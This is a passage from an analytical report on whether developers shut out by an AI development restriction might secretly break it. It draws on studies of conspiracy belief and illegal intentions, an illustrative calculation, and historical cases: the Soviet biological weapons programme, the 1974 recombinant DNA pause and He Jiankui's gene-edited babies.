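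In a replication, *Conspiracy Mentality, Self‑Efficacy, Self‑Control, Legal Cynicism, and Violent Extremist Intentions*, Iliș and Golu (2025) surveyed 677 Romanian adults and found a much weaker link. A person one standard deviation above the average in conspiracy belief scored about 0.24 points higher on violent intentions, on a scale from 1 to 7. Conspiracy belief, age and gender together accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in intentions. The link with conspiracy belief fell to zero when they added low self-control to the analysis. It also fell to zero when they added legal cynicism, the view that laws and legal authorities lack legitimacy, which raised the share of variation explained to 29 percent.

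None of the three interactions found in the German sample replicated in the Romanian one. The interaction with self-efficacy was in the same direction and narrowly missed statistical significance, so a small effect remains possible. The Romanian sample was a convenience sample, recruited partly through social media and university classes, so it was less representative than the German one.

The link may disappear for either of two reasons. Cynical people may be drawn to both conspiracy theories and violence, in which case belief in a plot has no effect of its own. Or the belief may work by making people cynical. For example, a founder who decides that the regulator is corrupt may stop respecting its rules and then feel free to break them. In that case, adjusting for cynicism removes the effect the researchers were looking for. Iliș and Golu measured everything at the same time, so their data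 fit both explanations. Either way, lack of respect for the law looks like a better warning sign than belief in a plot.

### Legal and illegal action

Experiments can provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *Resolving the Puzzle of Conspiracy Worldview and Political Activism*, Imhoff, Dieterle and Lamberty (2021) asked participants to imagine holding one of three views of their society. In the low-conspiracy version, they saw the government and media as trustworthy. In the intermediate version, they sometimes wondered whether secret groups had influence. In the high-conspiracy version, they felt sure that a few powerful groups decided everything and that politicians were puppets. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to take various political actions. The researchers classified lawful actions as normative and clearly illegal ones as non-normative.

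The final analysis included 138 people in Germany and 255 in a repeat of the experiment in the United States. In both countries, participants in the high-conspiracy condition were much less willing to act legally than those in the low-conspiracy condition (d = −1.00 in Germany and −0.81 in the United States) and much more willing to act illegally (d = 1.01 and 1.02). The intermediate condition increased willingness to act illegally about as much as the high one did, so in this experiment mere suspicion was enough to produce the effect. Participants still preferred legal action overall.

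The reasoning applies easily to an excluded developer. If the appeals board is part of the plot, an appeal is a waste of time, and if the people who wrote the rule ignore the law, there seems little reason to obey it. But Imhoff and colleagues changed the society that participants imagined, not their beliefs about the real one. Their results show that ordinary people find illegal action more reasonable when they imagine a society run by secret groups. The researchers also told participants to assume that they had the necessary resources and abilities, which a developer may lack at step five.

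PsyPost's *Trump voters who believed conspiracy theories* describes research on attitudes to the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Conspiracy belief predicted approval of the riot, but so did ordinary political participation, such as attending rallies and contacting politicians. People who use legal channels therefore don't necessarily reject illegal methods, and a regulator shouldn't assume that a developer who files comments and appeals will stay within the law.

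Most of this research concerns political violence, whereas rogue development would usually involve false paperwork, smuggled chips or undeclared computers. A study by Jolley and colleagues (2019), which Imhoff and colleagues cite, is closer to this kind of rule-breaking. It found that exposure to conspiracy theories increased people's intentions to commit everyday crimes. Imhoff and colleagues suggest that people may see such crimes as tit for tat, reasoning that if the powerful break the rules, everyone else can too. A founder could use the same excuse to evade a licence requirement without sympathy for violence.

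Exclusion could also radicalize people who don't believe in a conspiracy. Albath and co-authors cite studies that link exclusion to openness towards extreme groups (Hales and Williams, 2018) and to support for terrorist groups and their violence (Pfundmair, 2019). If exclusion radicalizes people directly, debunking conspiracy theories would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### From intention to behaviour

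People can say they might break a law without ever breaking one. *Linking conspiracy beliefs with violence* (2025) reviews 25 quantitative studies published from 2000 to 2023. Most were cross-sectional surveys of attitudes, and they found only a weak association between conspiracy belief and violent attitudes. The few studies of violent behaviour all used data on extremist offenders.

Data on offenders cannot show how dangerous conspiracy believers are in general. *Conspiratorial thinking and far right extremist attitudes* describes CREST's June 2019 German survey of 1,502 people, in which an average of 38.3 percent of respondents agreed across the questions measuring conspiracy mentality. Even if every violent extremist in Germany believed in a conspiracy, nearly all believers would still be peaceful. To estimate how likely a suspicious developer is to break a rule, researchers would have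 to follow both those who break it and those who don't.

*The relationship between conspiracy theory beliefs and political violence* (2024) distinguishes support for political violence from self-reported participation in it. Self-reports are better evidence of behaviour than answers to hypothetical questions, but some people boast and others conceal what they have done. Most conspiracy beliefs correlated significantly with violence or support for it, but the strength of the correlations varied considerably, partly with the theory's popularity. Results for one conspiracy theory therefore may not apply to another, and nobody has measured the correlation for theories about AI regulation.

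### Would skilled professionals behave differently?

AI developers differ from the usual study volunteers in ways that could raise or lower the risk.

Developers usually have more to lose than survey respondents, who risk nothing. An engineer who joins a secret project could lose a high salary and company shares, and might go to prison. But the restriction can leave developers with less to lose. If Tern, the invented start-up, has only one product and the regulator forbids it, the founder may be facing bankruptcy anyway, and breaking the rule may look like the only way to save the company.

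They are also more capable. The German survey's finding on self-efficacy implies that this makes belief in a plot more dangerous, but the Romanian survey did not confirm it, and self-efficacy is a measure of confidence rather than competence. In both surveys, people with low self-control reported stronger violent intentions. But running an undeclared data centre for a year takes patience and discretion, so an impulsive person is badly suited to it. Low self-control may therefore make someone more willing to break a rule at step four but less able to do so at step five.

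Finally, professionals have colleagues who might expose a secret project, and the risk grows with the number of employees. To take an invented example, if each of 20 employees independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance that nobody does is about 36 percent. With 100 employees, it is about 0.6 percent.

Colleagues can also encourage one another. Rottweiler and Gill describe how a story about a malicious enemy can unite an extremist group and push it towards violence. A milder version could happen in a start-up that has just lost its licence. Employees who doubt the founder's story would probably leave first, since they have the least reason to stay, and those who remain would hear less disagreement and be less likely to report anything. The calculation above would then be too optimistic, because employees' decisions to keep quiet would no longer be independent.

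### How many developers could reach the end?

The rough calculation below uses invented percentages to show which of these uncertainties matter most. It starts with 10,000 developers for whom step one already holds, and splits step four in two because many people who think a crime is justified never commit it. Each of the last two columns changes one percentage tenfold.

| Step | Invented share | Developers left | If the means are ten times more common | If belief in a plot is ten times rarer |
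|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut out while others continue | Everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Feel powerless, uncertain or rejected | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Explain the exclusion by a plot | 10% | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Think that breaking the rule is justified | 20% | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Decide to break it | 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Have the means | 1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

An expected number of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance that at least one developer gets to the end. That chance rises to about 63 percent if the means are ten times as common, and falls to about 1 percent if belief in a plot is ten times rarer.

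The calculation multiplies its steps together, so a tenfold change at any step changes the result tenfold. But half of the developers already feel powerless, uncertain or rejected, so that share can at most double. The share with the means could grow a hundredfold before reaching its limit, and it will tend to grow as computing gets cheaper.

If 1 percent of 10,000 developers have the means, only the beliefs of those 100 affect the result. A regulator with a limited budget would therefore learn more by talking to them than by surveying the whole industry. Those 100 also have less reason to feel powerless. If that made them one-tenth as likely as the average developer to suspect a plot, the expected number would again be 0.01.

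Some violations would have causes other than conspiracy belief. Suppose another 50 developers decide to break the rule for profit, and 1 percent of them have the means. They add 0.5 to the expected number of violations, five times as much as the believers do. Persuading every developer that there was no plot would then prevent only a sixth of the expected violations, while tighter control of chips could reduce violations by both groups.

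### When a small number matters

Whether 0.1 is a lot depends on what one violator could do. If a single secret project could release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and anyone could copy it, a 10 percent chance would be alarming. If those weapons could kill a million people, the expected 100,000 deaths would justify expensive precautions. The risk would be almost as serious if a single success would make the restriction pointless, for example by publishing the weights of a model that the restriction was meant to keep scarce.

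A small number of violators would matter little if each violation did only limited harm, as when a start-up trains a model slightly above a legal threshold. They would also matter less if inspectors could find a large project before it finished, or if lawful developers already had equally powerful models and good defences against misuse. If building a dangerous model took more than 10,000 advanced chips, the share of developers able to do so might be far below 1 percent, and the rest could not build one however suspicious they were.

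Numbers this small are also hard to check against experience. If the expected number of violations is 0.1, a regulator that detects every violation would see none about 90 percent of the time. If the true expected number were 1, it would still see none about 37 percent of the time. Seeing no violations after a restriction is therefore only weak evidence that excluded developers have accepted it.

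## The secret Soviet weapons programme after the 1972 ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. It appeared to work for years while the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme any country has ever had. A restriction can therefore seem effective because violations are well hidden. The convention binds every member equally, so the Soviet Union was not an excluded developer in the usual sense. But the Soviet security service told the country's weapons scientists that the United States was cheating too, and anyone who believed this would think the ban restrained only the countries that obeyed it.

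### A ban without inspections

President Nixon ended the US offensive programme in November 1969, but declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that he still allowed research on defences against biological attack. Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told the US Congress that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but that the Americans and Soviets dropped both provisions from the final text. A country that joined the treaty could therefore do research that closely resembled weapons work, call it defensive, and refuse inspections.

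According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Alibek and Handelman (1999), in *Biohazard*, date the founding decree to 1973. The book is a memoir by Ken Alibek, who became second-in-command of the programme's civilian arm and emigrated to the United States after resigning in 1992.

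That civilian arm, Biopreparat, officially made medicines, and its sites passed for ordinary factories and institutes. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes it as a nominally civilian organisation that managed a top-secret weapons programme. Alibek and Handelman estimate that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat. One new laboratory got most of its equipment from the United States and Britain, because the same machines have peaceful industrial uses.

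### How the secret came out

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and spread through a residential area, killing at least 68 people, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and were still defending this story a decade later. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal papers in which the Foreign Ministry cautiously suggested telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down within days.

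By then Britain and the United States already knew about the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, had defected to Britain in October 1989, and in May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. This makes motive harder to establish, because what the leaders believed depended partly on what they were told by subordinates with their own interests to protect.

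Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and in April he banned offensive work. But in a letter from that August, obtained by The Spectator (1993), the British foreign secretary and his American counterpart warned Moscow that parts of the programme seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Russia agreed in September to open its military laboratories, but the talks on access failed in 1996, and three laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia went back to denying that the offensive programme had ever existed.

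The secret lasted much longer than the earlier calculation about whistleblowers would have predicted. In that calculation, a project with 100 employees almost certainly came to light. The Soviet programme had hundreds of times as many people, yet its first defector came 17 years after the signing. Most of them could not have reported much. Alibek remembers factory workers at one site who had no idea what the young scientists beside them were training for. The scientists had signed a pledge of silence, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, watched them.

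### What the staff heard

Alibek joined the programme in 1975, aged about 25, after studying military medicine. A KGB officer told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty against biological weapons, but added that "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek replied that he believed it too. The conversation took five minutes, and he says that no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

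The KGB routinely told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union must therefore do the same. All the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed for their 2012 history of the programme had been required to attend these briefings. Some found them a crude appeal to patriotism but did the work anyway.

Belief in an American programme clearly helped with recruits who had scruples. One of Alibek's friends asked how doctors could do such things, and after four months Alibek himself tried to leave by having his father write to the defence minister, who refused. Alibek then settled down, by his own account because he enjoyed laboratory work, felt flattered by the minister's interest and was rising quickly. He believed in the American programme throughout, but in his case the belief was not enough to keep him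 willing, and much of his other motivation was ambition.

Alibek doubted Nixon because a small army unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American programme, was working on defence, and some former weapons scientists had joined it. Soviet intelligence found no concrete evidence of offensive work there, but Alibek and his colleagues remained certain that it was going on. The founder of Tern, the invented start-up, similarly treats the absence of any record as proof of a plot. Alibek and his colleagues also assumed that the American unit was a front because their own organisation, Biopreparat, was hiding weapons work behind a civilian disguise.

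The Soviets also had better grounds for suspicion. The United States had run a large offensive programme until 1969. Zilinskas quotes Raymond Garthoff, a former US intelligence analyst, on a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that reviewed evidence of that programme and called for matching preparations. The Soviet belief in an American programme was accurate until the programme ended, but the main evidence that it had ended was the word of a rival government. When the Soviet health minister visited Fort Detrick in 1972, the promised conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

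### The American deception

The United States also told lies that made its honest announcement harder to believe. From 1965, according to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's decision, and without the knowledge of other agencies, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, names Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans, as one of the channels.

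While Soviet leaders were deciding whether to expand their programme, their intelligence services were receiving direct reports of an American one. An officer who trusted these reports had fairly good evidence for a conspiracy theory that was nonetheless false. The recruit of 1975 believed the same theory with almost no evidence, only the word of a KGB man.

Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered, and Leitenberg has been on both sides. In the 2012 book, he and Zilinskas wrote that false beliefs about the Americans may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. But in his testimony two years later, Leitenberg said that the deception had not affected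 the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists. He also noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but this is weak evidence because the papers date from at least 15 years after the messages stopped.

The two positions are compatible. Soviet leaders could have decided to cheat for other reasons and then built more of one weapon because they thought the Americans were building it.

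### Who needed the belief?

Some of the people who promoted the new programme needed to be able to point to an American threat, whether or not one existed. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted to bring genetic engineering to the Soviet Union, where the official doctrines of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had crippled biology for decades. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the new techniques were vital for defence. He is also said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Almost all the former scientists interviewed for the 2012 book considered him the most influential advocate, and several said he had no personal interest in weapons.

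His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and was in danger of losing it. The programme had stagnated by the late 1960s, and some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Nixon's announcement, based partly on the view that biological weapons had little military use, may have strengthened their case. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably countered by claiming that the Americans had merely moved their work to companies and universities. Military intelligence, which habitually exaggerated American capabilities to get funding for projects it favoured, could have backed him up. No minutes of these arguments are available, so this part is informed guesswork.

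The generals also had strategic reasons for the programme. They thought the United States was ahead in the arms race, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. A secret weapon would be most useful against an enemy that had given up its own and stopped expecting an attack. On this reading, American honesty made cheating more attractive, whereas it would have made cheating less attractive if the Soviets had been acting on sincere suspicion. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that cooperation with the West was temporary and that massive military programmes would continue. However, Leitenberg found that the finished weapons could not have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska, so Europe and China are more plausible targets.

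It is unclear how far up the Soviet hierarchy people sincerely believed in a secret American programme. Zilinskas argues that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known there wasn't one because they saw the raw reports. Alibek came to the same view, reasoning that such capable services would have found an American programme if it had existed. Both are inferences, and the argument from raw reports is weaker for 1971, when those reports included the planted ones. It is more convincing for later years, because Soviet intelligence never found an American programme between 1971 and 1992, while the Soviet one kept growing.

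The programme's age also suggests that suspicion was not the original cause. It began in 1928, when, as Leitenberg points out, no other country had one. Zilinskas lists six factors to explain the decision of the early 1970s, and American cheating appears among them only as a claim that the scientists made to win funding.

The closest thing to a test of the rival explanations came in December 1991, when a Soviet delegation of 13 toured four American sites. Military intelligence had briefed them with satellite photographs, including one of a round building that they were told might be a test chamber but that turned out to store road salt. At another site, an officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it was real. Alibek saw rusty doors, dusty floors and a notebook last used in 1973, and learned that Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in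 the Soviet programme. He had arrived suspicious and left convinced that the Americans had stopped, though some of the officers with him disagreed.

Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had told the delegation to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons". That instruction alone is consistent with sincere belief in an American programme, since a believer would expect to find such evidence, but what followed is not. Kalinin helped to prepare a summary claiming that the delegation's observations proved an American programme existed, and sent it to the Kremlin. The military recommended that Russia's offensive research continue, and Alibek resigned.

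Kalinin's behaviour makes more sense if he was defending an organisation that needed an enemy than if he feared the Americans, because the report should have eased that fear. The evidence is limited, though, because Alibek disliked Kalinin and heard the instruction second-hand, and his memoir isn't always reliable. He describes intercontinental missiles as a means of delivering biological weapons, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a working system of this kind. The episode also took place twenty years after the original decision, so it is better evidence of why the programme survived than of why it grew.

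The belief that the Americans were cheating looks more like a justification than a cause. It probably helped Ovchinnikov and Smirnov win over doubtful generals, and it gave the staff a reason not to feel like criminals. But some scientists took part without finding it convincing, and the programme's managers still defended it after the evidence contradicted it. Military advantage and the interests of the institutes explain the expansion better, although Leitenberg and Zilinskas regard the motive as unresolved, and the Russian archives that could settle the question are closed.

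### From a superpower to a start-up

A ban that applies equally to everyone removes the complaint that others may openly do what you may not, but participants can still suspect each other of doing it in secret. Public gestures do little to reduce this suspicion. Soviet officials were unconvinced even after Nixon let journalists watch the destruction of American stocks. The permitted defensive research kept the suspicion alive, and research on safety or defence might do the same under an AI halt that nobody could verify. An intelligence agency can make things worse by spreading false stories about secret work to confuse a rival, which gives the rival's hawks an argument for breaking the agreement.

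Visits seem to have worked better than announcements. Alibek changed his mind within two weeks of visiting the American sites, after being certain for 16 years. Western experts who visited Soviet sites in January 1991 rightly came away more suspicious, even though their hosts were actively hiding things. But two sets of visits are a small sample, and other Soviet officers remained suspicious in Arkansas after seeing the same dusty rooms as Alibek.

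The case is also a poor guide to how often a universal ban leads to cheating. It is famous because the cheating was so large, and most of the convention's roughly 140 signatories have no comparable record of violations.

The comparison is weakest for private AI developers, who would have to hide their work from the state. The Soviet government ran the weapons programme and concealed it. By Alibek's figures, it spent close to a billion dollars on biological weapons in 1990. It used prisoners to build the facilities, the KGB guarded the sites, and no Soviet court would have prosecuted anyone for breaking the treaty. A start-up that kept working after losing its licence would have none of this protection. Its founder would also be taking a personal risk, while Soviet scientists gained money, rank and equipment by doing what the ban prohibited. We therefore can't infer from the Soviet example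 whether believing that a rival is cheating would be enough to make someone defy their own government.

Something like Alibek's five-minute talk with the KGB officer could also happen at a company. A founder with a secret project could tell a nervous engineer that the big laboratories were all training forbidden models anyway. The founder would not have to believe this, and the engineer could not easily check whether it was true.

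## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and the gene-edited babies of 2018

In July 1974, eleven American scientists publicly asked biologists everywhere to put off certain genetic engineering experiments. Some Europeans suspected an American trick, but historians have found no breach of the pause. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had secretly edited, against his country's rules and apparently without believing that anyone was plotting against him. The two cases suggest that belief in a plot is not the main cause of secret work.

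### Who called the pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different sources that scientists join in the laboratory, often to copy it inside bacteria. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, phoned Berg to object. Pollack reportedly told the class that nobody should "do the first, most messy experiments in secret" and then reveal them at a press conference (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted colleagues and shelved the experiment.

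By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed a much easier way of copying foreign DNA in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In an open letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment voluntarily:

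- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or to other viral DNA.

The committee asked for care, but not a halt, in copying other animal DNA. It acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause might mean losing some worthwhile experiments. Boyer and Cohen both signed, though they had a great deal to gain from the new method. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) notes that the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

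### From a halt to graded containment

The letter had called for an international meeting, and in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. On the last morning, seven months after the halt began, Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, proposed a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people then voted against the organisers' full statement. One was Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Another was James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without such strict rules.

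In its place, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched experiments to four levels of containment. The lowest required laboratory coats and banned eating and smoking at work. The next banned pipetting by mouth. The third required gloves, laboratories kept at low air pressure, and bacteria that would struggle to multiply outside the laboratory. The highest added airlocks, showers and waste treatment. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The organisers wanted the standards to start strict and be revised as scientists learned more.

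The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference and issued detailed guidelines in 1976. It did not loosen them substantially until the end of 1978, after scientists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous.

### A suspicion in Europe

The pause applied equally to everyone, but the Americans had a head start. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a 1975 interview in which Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled someone telling him that the Americans were creating "a closed shop". In this person's view, the Americans had already obtained interesting results and would probably go on exploring them while persuading everyone else to stop. Weissmann did not vouch for the theory, but said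 that "the idea was around".

The allegation that the Americans would cheat is conspiratorial, and nobody has produced evidence for it. The suspicion of self-interest was more reasonable. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause. The application relied on earlier experiments, so it broke no promise, but it was not widely known among researchers before or during Asilomar. Shortly before the conference, Stanford staff discussed how it would look to claim the technique while advising other scientists to go slow. A European who had found out about the application would have had some evidence for the "closed shop".

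European biologists also had a lawful way to protect their interests. Their association, the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), helped sponsor the conference, and Brenner, a member, joined the organising committee. EMBO's advisers later lobbied for looser rules on both sides of the Atlantic. In 1977 they approved an experiment in France that would have needed a more secure laboratory in the United States, and one of them told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict. The following month American and European virologists held a workshop and recommended less containment for most viruses. The NIH adopted most of their advice that December.

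As far as the record shows, the fear of falling behind led to lobbying rather than secret work. The evidence of suspicion is thin, because Weissmann was repeating someone else's remark and we don't know whether that person had any experiments to postpone.

### Why did scientists keep to it?

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", and Grace agrees. But nobody enforced it, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. The claim also applies only to open science. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. But the secret Soviet weapons programme was taking up genetic engineering in the same years, and would not have reported a breach.

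The pause ended before the conference's graded rules existed, so those rules cannot explain why scientists kept to it. The promise of a conference may have made waiting easier, but several other explanations are plausible.

The field was small, and the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that this made a voluntary consensus easier to reach. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* likewise lists a small field among the conditions that favour self-restraint, along with support from gatekeepers such as journals and the threat of government action. That list comes from only six cases, one of which is Asilomar.

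Most American researchers in the field also depended on NIH money, which other scientists helped to allocate. The NIH did not make the pause a condition of funding, as it later did with its guidelines, but a biologist who ignored the pause would still have needed the goodwill of colleagues who had kept it. Breaking the pause in secret would have brought little credit, because scientists have to publish to show that they were first. The pause was also short and left plenty of other work to do.

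A single episode can't show which of these mattered most. Funding is probably not the whole explanation, because companies that did not depend on the NIH later followed its guidelines. Grace reports that they did so more strictly than most universities. They had money to spend on safety, and Grace also credits social pressure.

### Complaints, critics and a breach

Scientists openly complained about the process. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, was offended because the version of the letter in *Nature* left out a word, which made it seem to ban his long-standing research. Boyer later said that the attempt to avoid government regulation had seemed self-serving. Watson recalled spending a couple of years thinking about regulations rather than science. Grace also reports a claim, based on accounts from Cohen and Boyer, that the atmosphere at Asilomar made people afraid to vote as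 they believed. If so, more people were opposed than the four or five who voted against.

Other critics thought the scientists had too much control. Berg chose the final guest list himself. Science for the People, an activist scientists' group, sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer moratorium, but the conference never formally discussed it. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, had proposed discussing eugenics and who should direct the research, and the organisers did not invite him. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of military uses and of genetic engineering in humans. The critics' complaint about who was making the decisions was accurate whether or not the safety rules were sound.

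The best-documented breach was of the 1976 guidelines, not the moratorium. Yi recounts that early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, was trying to clone the rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, which he mistakenly believed the NIH had cleared. The team learned of the error on 4 February but kept working with the material and destroyed it only later. Some people also suspected that the team had not done its published experiment as described, because it finished the experiment only three weeks after the NIH certified the plasmid named in the paper.

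Several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The breach began as a mistake, and competition is the most likely reason it continued.

Boyer found a legal way around the same rules. The NIH worried that natural animal DNA might carry unknown and dangerous fragments, so Genentech, the company he co-founded in 1976, arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. In 1978 its scientists used this gene to make insulin in bacteria, without the high-security laboratory that the natural human gene would have required.

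### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. This was close to what Pollack had warned against in 1971, a messy first experiment done in secret and then presented to the world.

Chinese guidelines allowed researchers to grow edited embryos for no more than 14 days and prohibited implanting them, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. Other rules limited fertility treatment for parents with HIV, such as the twins' father. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* notes that a 2015 international summit had also called it irresponsible to create edited babies before scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus".

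In a manuscript, He Jiankui wrote that a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee had approved the study in March 2017. The hospital denied reviewing it and alleged that someone had forged the signatures. He Jiankui also probably switched blood samples and kept the truth from many of the fertility staff. These steps suggest that he knew the rules and expected an honest application to fail.

*Making sense of it all* describes a "circle of trust", a substantial number of people around the world whom He Jiankui had told about the experiment in varying detail. None of them told the public or the wider scientific community. Earlier disclosure might have prevented the twins' birth, or at least the later birth of a third edited child. Most of the circle worked outside his organisation, so they had no obvious internal channel for raising concerns. In the earlier calculation about whistleblowers, each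 extra person who knew made exposure more likely. But here he had chosen whom to tell, which makes their silence less surprising.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Chinese state media reported that the court found the three had forged ethics documents, deceived doctors into implanting edited embryos, and acted for fame and profit.

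### Ambition without a plot

He Jiankui said he had removed "the doorway through which HIV enters" so that the girls would be harder to infect. Experts immediately objected that existing methods already stop fathers from passing on the virus, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. He may still have been sincere, but the medical benefit is a weak reason to take such a risk, so ambition is a more likely motive.

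The evidence that He Jiankui acted out of ambition is suggestive but not conclusive. He held positions in several companies, but his financial connections and the support he received from institutions remain unclear, according to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*. The court may have had a reason to emphasise personal greed, since evidence of official support would have embarrassed the state. Fame seems a better explanation than money, because he hid the work while others could stop it, then publicised it around the time of a major summit on genome editing in Hong Kong.

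None of these accounts describes him as feeling persecuted before the experiment. The rules did not single him out, and he had no obvious reason to think that others could openly do what he could not. In a video released with the announcement, he said he expected controversy and would accept criticism on behalf of families who needed the technology. This shows that he expected disapproval, but not that he believed in a plot against him. The evidence is limited because the court and the ethicists focused mainly on consent, safety and approval and had little reason to ask what he believed about his critics.

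He Jiankui had far more reason to feel persecuted after the experiment than before it. Braun and Meacham (2019) report in *The trust game* that his own university condemned the work and that 122 Chinese scientists called it "extremely unfair" to honest researchers. He then lost his job and went to prison. Even if he came to see all this as a plot, it could not have caused the experiment, because it happened afterwards.

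### Comparing the two rules

| | The 1974 pause | The rules on edited embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | Scientists in the field, including some whose work it affected | Chinese regulators, with a separate appeal from an international summit |
| How long would it last? | Until scientists had assessed the risks, with a conference planned for early 1975 | Indefinitely |
| What was the route back to permitted work? | The conference, then containment matched to the risk | Evidence of safety and a broad social consensus, with no date for either |
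| What was the reward for being first? | Credit for particular results, since others had already copied foreign genes in bacteria | Credit for the first gene-edited babies |

The 1974 pause looks easier to accept on every point of comparison. The scientists who called for it consulted the people it restricted, which should make a restriction easier to accept, according to research on fair procedures. A scientist who waited a few months could also expect an answer. He Jiankui had no date by which to expect one, and a rival might have produced gene-edited babies first if he had waited.

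But scientists had helped write the later rule too, so their authorship did not guarantee compliance. *Trust in Science* points out that the debates over recombinant DNA and CRISPR followed a similar course, from informal discussions among scientists to a published call for a ban and then a larger conference.

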